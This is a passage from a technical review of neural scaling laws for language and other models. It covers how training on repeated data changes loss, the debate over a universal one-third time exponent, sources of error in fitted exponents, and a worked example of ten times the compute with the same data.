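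Lovelace and colleagues then trained the configurations that each formula predicts to be best. With 250 million distinct tokens and a budget of $5\times10^{18}$ operations, the Chinchilla formula's configuration of 280 million parameters and 12 epochs reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 25.3. Muennighoff's formula gave 500 million parameters and 7 epochs, which reached 23.9. The formula from Lovelace and colleagues gave 700 million parameters and 5 epochs, which reached 22.9.

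Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with a run on fresh data at equal compute. Over models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 epochs, the extra loss followed a single variable:

$$\Delta L\approx0.0203\,z^{1.07}\ \text{bits per byte},\qquad z=(E-1)\,\frac{m}{n},$$

with $m$ here including the embedding parameters. About a quarter of the repeated runs that had a one-epoch counterpart on the same data ended with a higher loss than that counterpart, which no effective-data formula can reproduce.

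Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong's variable explains why, since the answer depends on whether the amount of data is fixed or grows with the model. With 1 billion distinct tokens, the lowest loss came after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters and about 4 for a model with 2 billion. When the data grew in proportion to the model, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

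Their measurements also suggest that larger datasets can be repeated more. Repeated tokens fall to half the value of fresh ones after about $2.7\,(S/m)^{0.24}$ epochs. Substituting $S=nE$ and solving for $E$ gives about $3.7\,(n/m)^{0.32}$ epochs, so for a given model, ten times as much data supports about twice as many useful epochs. The linear theory predicts this kind of growth for hard problems, although the measured exponent is uncertain. In Chai and Xiong's runs with 1 billion tokens, the loss was lowest after about $4.5\,(n/m)^{0.51}$ epochs. For $n=2.5m$ this formula gives 7 epochs, but they measured about 4 in another experiment with slightly different models.

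No formula in $m$, $n$ and $S$ can be complete, because the order of the repeats also matters. Replaying each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte at the same counts. The training recipe matters too. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty constant $P$ by about 70 percent. It also raised the loss of single-epoch runs, so strong weight decay helps only above a certain compute budget.

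### Repetition in other fields

Particle physicists routinely train for many epochs because simulating collisions takes a lot of compute. Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, trained transformers to identify which particle produced a jet, a narrow spray of collision debris. With one pass over the data, the loss above its floor fell as $n^{-0.22}$. They then trained models large enough to overfit and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. The exponent was the same, but the constant in front was smaller.

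The ratio of the two constants, 7.22 and 5.79, implies that training to the best epoch reaches the same loss as a single pass over $(7.22/5.79)^{1/0.22}\approx2.7$ times as much data, or between about 2 and 5 times given the uncertainty in the second constant. It takes roughly ten times the compute of the best single-pass run with the same loss. The exponent stays the same with repetition, as the linear theory predicts for an easy problem. The two fits are not fully independent, because Vigl and colleagues fixed the floor of the single-pass fit at the value they had found with repetition.

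Training repeatedly on the same data can also break a power law. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) trained networks to predict the forces between atoms for 100 epochs. The lowest loss at each compute budget followed a power law at first, then departed from it as the models overfitted. Data augmentation, which gives the network altered copies of its examples, restored the single-pass compute exponent of about 0.14. In fine-tuning on long written-out reasoning, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that several epochs on a small dataset can beat one epoch on a larger one at the same number of updates. The model already has most of its abilities before fine-tuning, so this result is weak evidence about training from scratch.

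### Is the time exponent always one third?

In the linear theory the time exponent is $(a-1)/b$, which depends on the data. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that for language models it is always close to 1/3. Their argument rests on the softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. When the correct distribution is concentrated on a few outcomes, the softmax becomes strongly nonlinear and the gradients shrink as a power of training time. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* supplies the derivation. With $w$ for width and $\ell$ for depth, their full law is

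$$L=L_\infty+c_\tau\,\tau^{-1/3}+\frac{c_w}{w}+\frac{c_\ell}{\ell}.$$

In this view, the data change only the coefficients. Liu and Gore also conclude that pre-training is limited by the number of steps and that reusing data may lower the loss further if the dataset is large and diverse enough.

Their most direct evidence comes from Pythia, a family of eight open language models trained on the same text. Fits to four of the models, with the exponent left free, gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. For Hoffmann's runs, the published data exponent of 0.28 and a later refit of 0.37 lie on either side of 1/3. These results show that 1/3 describes large language models reasonably well, but they don't test whether the exponent is universal, because all these models learned from broadly similar text.

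Bryant and Liu's fits cover more varied data and are evidence against a universal exponent. Wherever the interval for the exponent of $S$ is narrow, it excludes 1/3. The exponent ranges from 0.58 to 1.31 across the four sets of repeated-data runs that use a softmax, and is 0.67 for Darcy flow, the one set without a softmax. But these exponents come from a formula with two other terms and a fitted floor, and the training term is often small. On MNIST it makes up less than 1 percent of $h$ at the centre of the data.

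The jet-tagging result is cleaner. Vigl and colleagues used a softmax over ten classes, one batch size and one learning rate, so in a single pass the number of examples is proportional to training time. Their exponent of 0.22 (68 percent interval 0.21 to 0.23) is inconsistent with 1/3. Liu and Gore could reply that jets of different types overlap, so the correct distributions are not peaked. They allow for an early regime with flatter distributions, in which the exponent depends on the data, and they mention a theory based on language statistics that predicts data exponents of 0.14 to 0.19, consistent with early training. Because they allow for this regime, their claim is hard to refute unless someone measures how peaked the distributions are before looking at the loss curve.

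Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, offer a way to test it. They trained transformers of several sizes on images and on chess games, each for the length that makes the best use of compute. After subtracting the floor and dividing by the final value, the loss curves for all sizes coincided. A sum of power laws in time and parameters explains this when the learning rate is constant. If $p$ is the time exponent and $r$ the ratio of the parameter exponent to it, then at a fraction $x$ of the run the normalised loss is

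$$\frac{r\,x^{-p}+1}{r+1}.$$

For chess, $r$ was about 1, so one tenth of the way through a run, the loss above the floor should be 1.58 times its final value if $p=1/3$, 1.29 times if $p=0.2$ and 2.08 times if $p=0.5$. If the exponent is universal, every softmax model with $r=1$ should have a ratio of 1.58, whatever its data. The collapse doesn't distinguish between the two theories, because both predict it across model sizes on a single task.

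Liu and Gore predict $r=1$, because their parameter exponent at the best network shape is also 1/3. In the linear theory of hard tasks, $r$ equals the spectrum exponent $b$, so a value near 1 would require a slowly decaying spectrum.

### How a fitted exponent goes wrong

Most of the disputed values lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and ordinary fitting errors can move an exponent across this whole range. The most common cause is a wrong estimate of the loss floor. Suppose the true loss is $2+1{,}000\,n^{-1/3}$, which falls from 3.00 at a billion tokens to 2.22 at 100 billion. An experimenter who assumes a floor of 1.9 will measure an average exponent of 0.27, and one who assumes 2.1 will measure 0.45. For Hoffmann's runs, Bryant and Liu's interval for the floor runs from 0.42 to 1.88. Qiu and colleagues found that their curves coincide only when the subtracted floor is close to the right value, which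 provides an independent check on the floor.

Learning-rate schedules distort the exponent when loss is plotted against updates instead of training time $\tau$, the sum of the learning rates over all updates. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, so the first half of the updates accounts for 76 percent of the training time. The second half doubles the number of updates but increases training time by only 32 percent. Over that half, a loss that falls as $\tau^{-1/3}$ would show an exponent of 0.13 instead of 1/3 when plotted against updates.

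Lowering the learning rate also lowers the loss directly, by reducing the noise from small batches, which pushes the apparent exponent the other way. Qiu and colleagues showed that the sum of power laws fits the loss of their image transformers at a constant learning rate but fails under most other schedules. They predicted the loss under those schedules by adding a correction to the constant-rate curve, proportional to the change in learning rate and the size of the gradient noise.

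This problem affects separate runs of different lengths less if they have the same schedule shape, but batch size can still affect the measured exponent. Engineers often use larger batches for longer runs and raise the step size as the square root of the batch size. If the batch size grows as $S^{s}$, training time grows as $S^{1-s/2}$. A time exponent of 1/3 then becomes a data exponent of 0.28 when $s=0.32$, so Hoffmann's value could be consistent with Liu and Gore's.

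All of these errors are hard to detect when the fitting range is short. Over a tenfold range of data, exponents of 0.28 and 1/3 give data terms that differ by 13 percent. If the data term is a tenth of the loss, the predicted losses differ by about 1 percent.

Two regimes can also look like a single power law. Liu and Gore fitted Farseer's runs with a data exponent of 1/3 and found good agreement. Bryant and Liu fitted the same runs with a sum of two power laws, with exponents 0.43 and 0.16. At the average model size, the local exponent of this sum is 0.31 at the smallest dataset, 0.26 in the middle and 0.22 at the largest. The two fits are hard to tell apart within the measured range, but beyond it the sum predicts slower progress.

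### Ten times the compute on the same data

Suppose an engineer has trained a model with 500 million parameters once on 10 billion tokens, and now has ten times the compute but no new text. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train 1.6 billion parameters on 32 billion tokens, or 3.2 epochs. The table gives two predictions of the loss, both using Bryant and Liu's constants for Muennighoff's runs. The first treats every token as new by setting $n=S$, as a Chinchilla-type fit would. The second keeps $n$ at 10 billion. Losses are in nats per token.

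| Compute | Parameters | Tokens processed | Epochs with fixed data | Loss if every token is new | Loss with 10 billion distinct tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.5 billion | 10 billion | 1 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| 10× | 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 3.2 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| 100× | 5 billion | 100 billion | 10 | 2.46 | 2.62 |

The two predictions are nearly the same for the first tenfold increase, and the fixed dataset still gives 85 percent of the expected improvement. This fits the finding that the first few epochs are almost as good as fresh data. The next tenfold increase gives only 37 percent. The compute exponent, measured above the fitted floor of 2.11, stays near 0.2 if every token is new but drops from 0.17 to 0.06 with fixed data.

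At ten times the compute, the gap is 1.8 percent of the loss. This is well below the formula's typical error of 6 percent on the Muennighoff runs that used the most compute, so a single measurement could not show which prediction is right. At a hundred times the compute, the gap is about 7 percent, similar to the error.

Chai and Xiong's penalty gives a more pessimistic prediction for the second tenfold increase in compute. At about four bytes per token, it adds 0.02 nats to the fresh-data prediction at ten times the compute and 0.28 at a hundred times. The loss would then rise from 2.67 to 2.74, so the second increase would make the model worse. Their penalty applies to the loss at the end of training, whereas Bryant and Liu's formula is meant to predict the loss at the best checkpoint. Early stopping or stronger weight decay would remove part of the difference.

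Choosing a different model size does not help much. In the three-resource fit, the lowest loss possible with 10 billion tokens and unlimited compute is 2.60, reached by a model of about 3.7 billion parameters. Larger models do worse, however long they train. The engineer with ten times the original compute is within 0.09 of the 2.60 limit.

### Forecasts that extend compute trends

A forecast that extends a Chinchilla-type curve along a trend in compute assumes that distinct data grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much distinct text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that web data grow roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, so at some point this assumption fails. The loss will stay near the old curve at first, because repeating the data for a few epochs raises it only slightly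 compared with training on new data. A forecaster who checks only the next tenfold increase in compute may therefore miss the problem.

When data are the limiting resource, forecasts of loss should be based on how fast the supply of data grows. In the three-resource fit to Muennighoff's runs, the lowest excess loss reachable with unlimited compute falls as $n^{-p_np_m/(p_m+q)}$, or about $n^{-0.28}$. If the supply of usable text doubled over a decade, this limit would fall by only 18 percent, regardless of how much compute became available.

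Progress could be faster than this with stronger weight decay or data augmentation, which reduce the harm from repeating data, or with a better optimiser, which lowers the loss more per token. The constants in Bryant and Liu's formula depend on such choices, so a change of recipe requires a new fit. The formula also predicts only the loss on text like the training data. Forecasting what models will be able to do requires a measured relation between that loss and performance on tasks.
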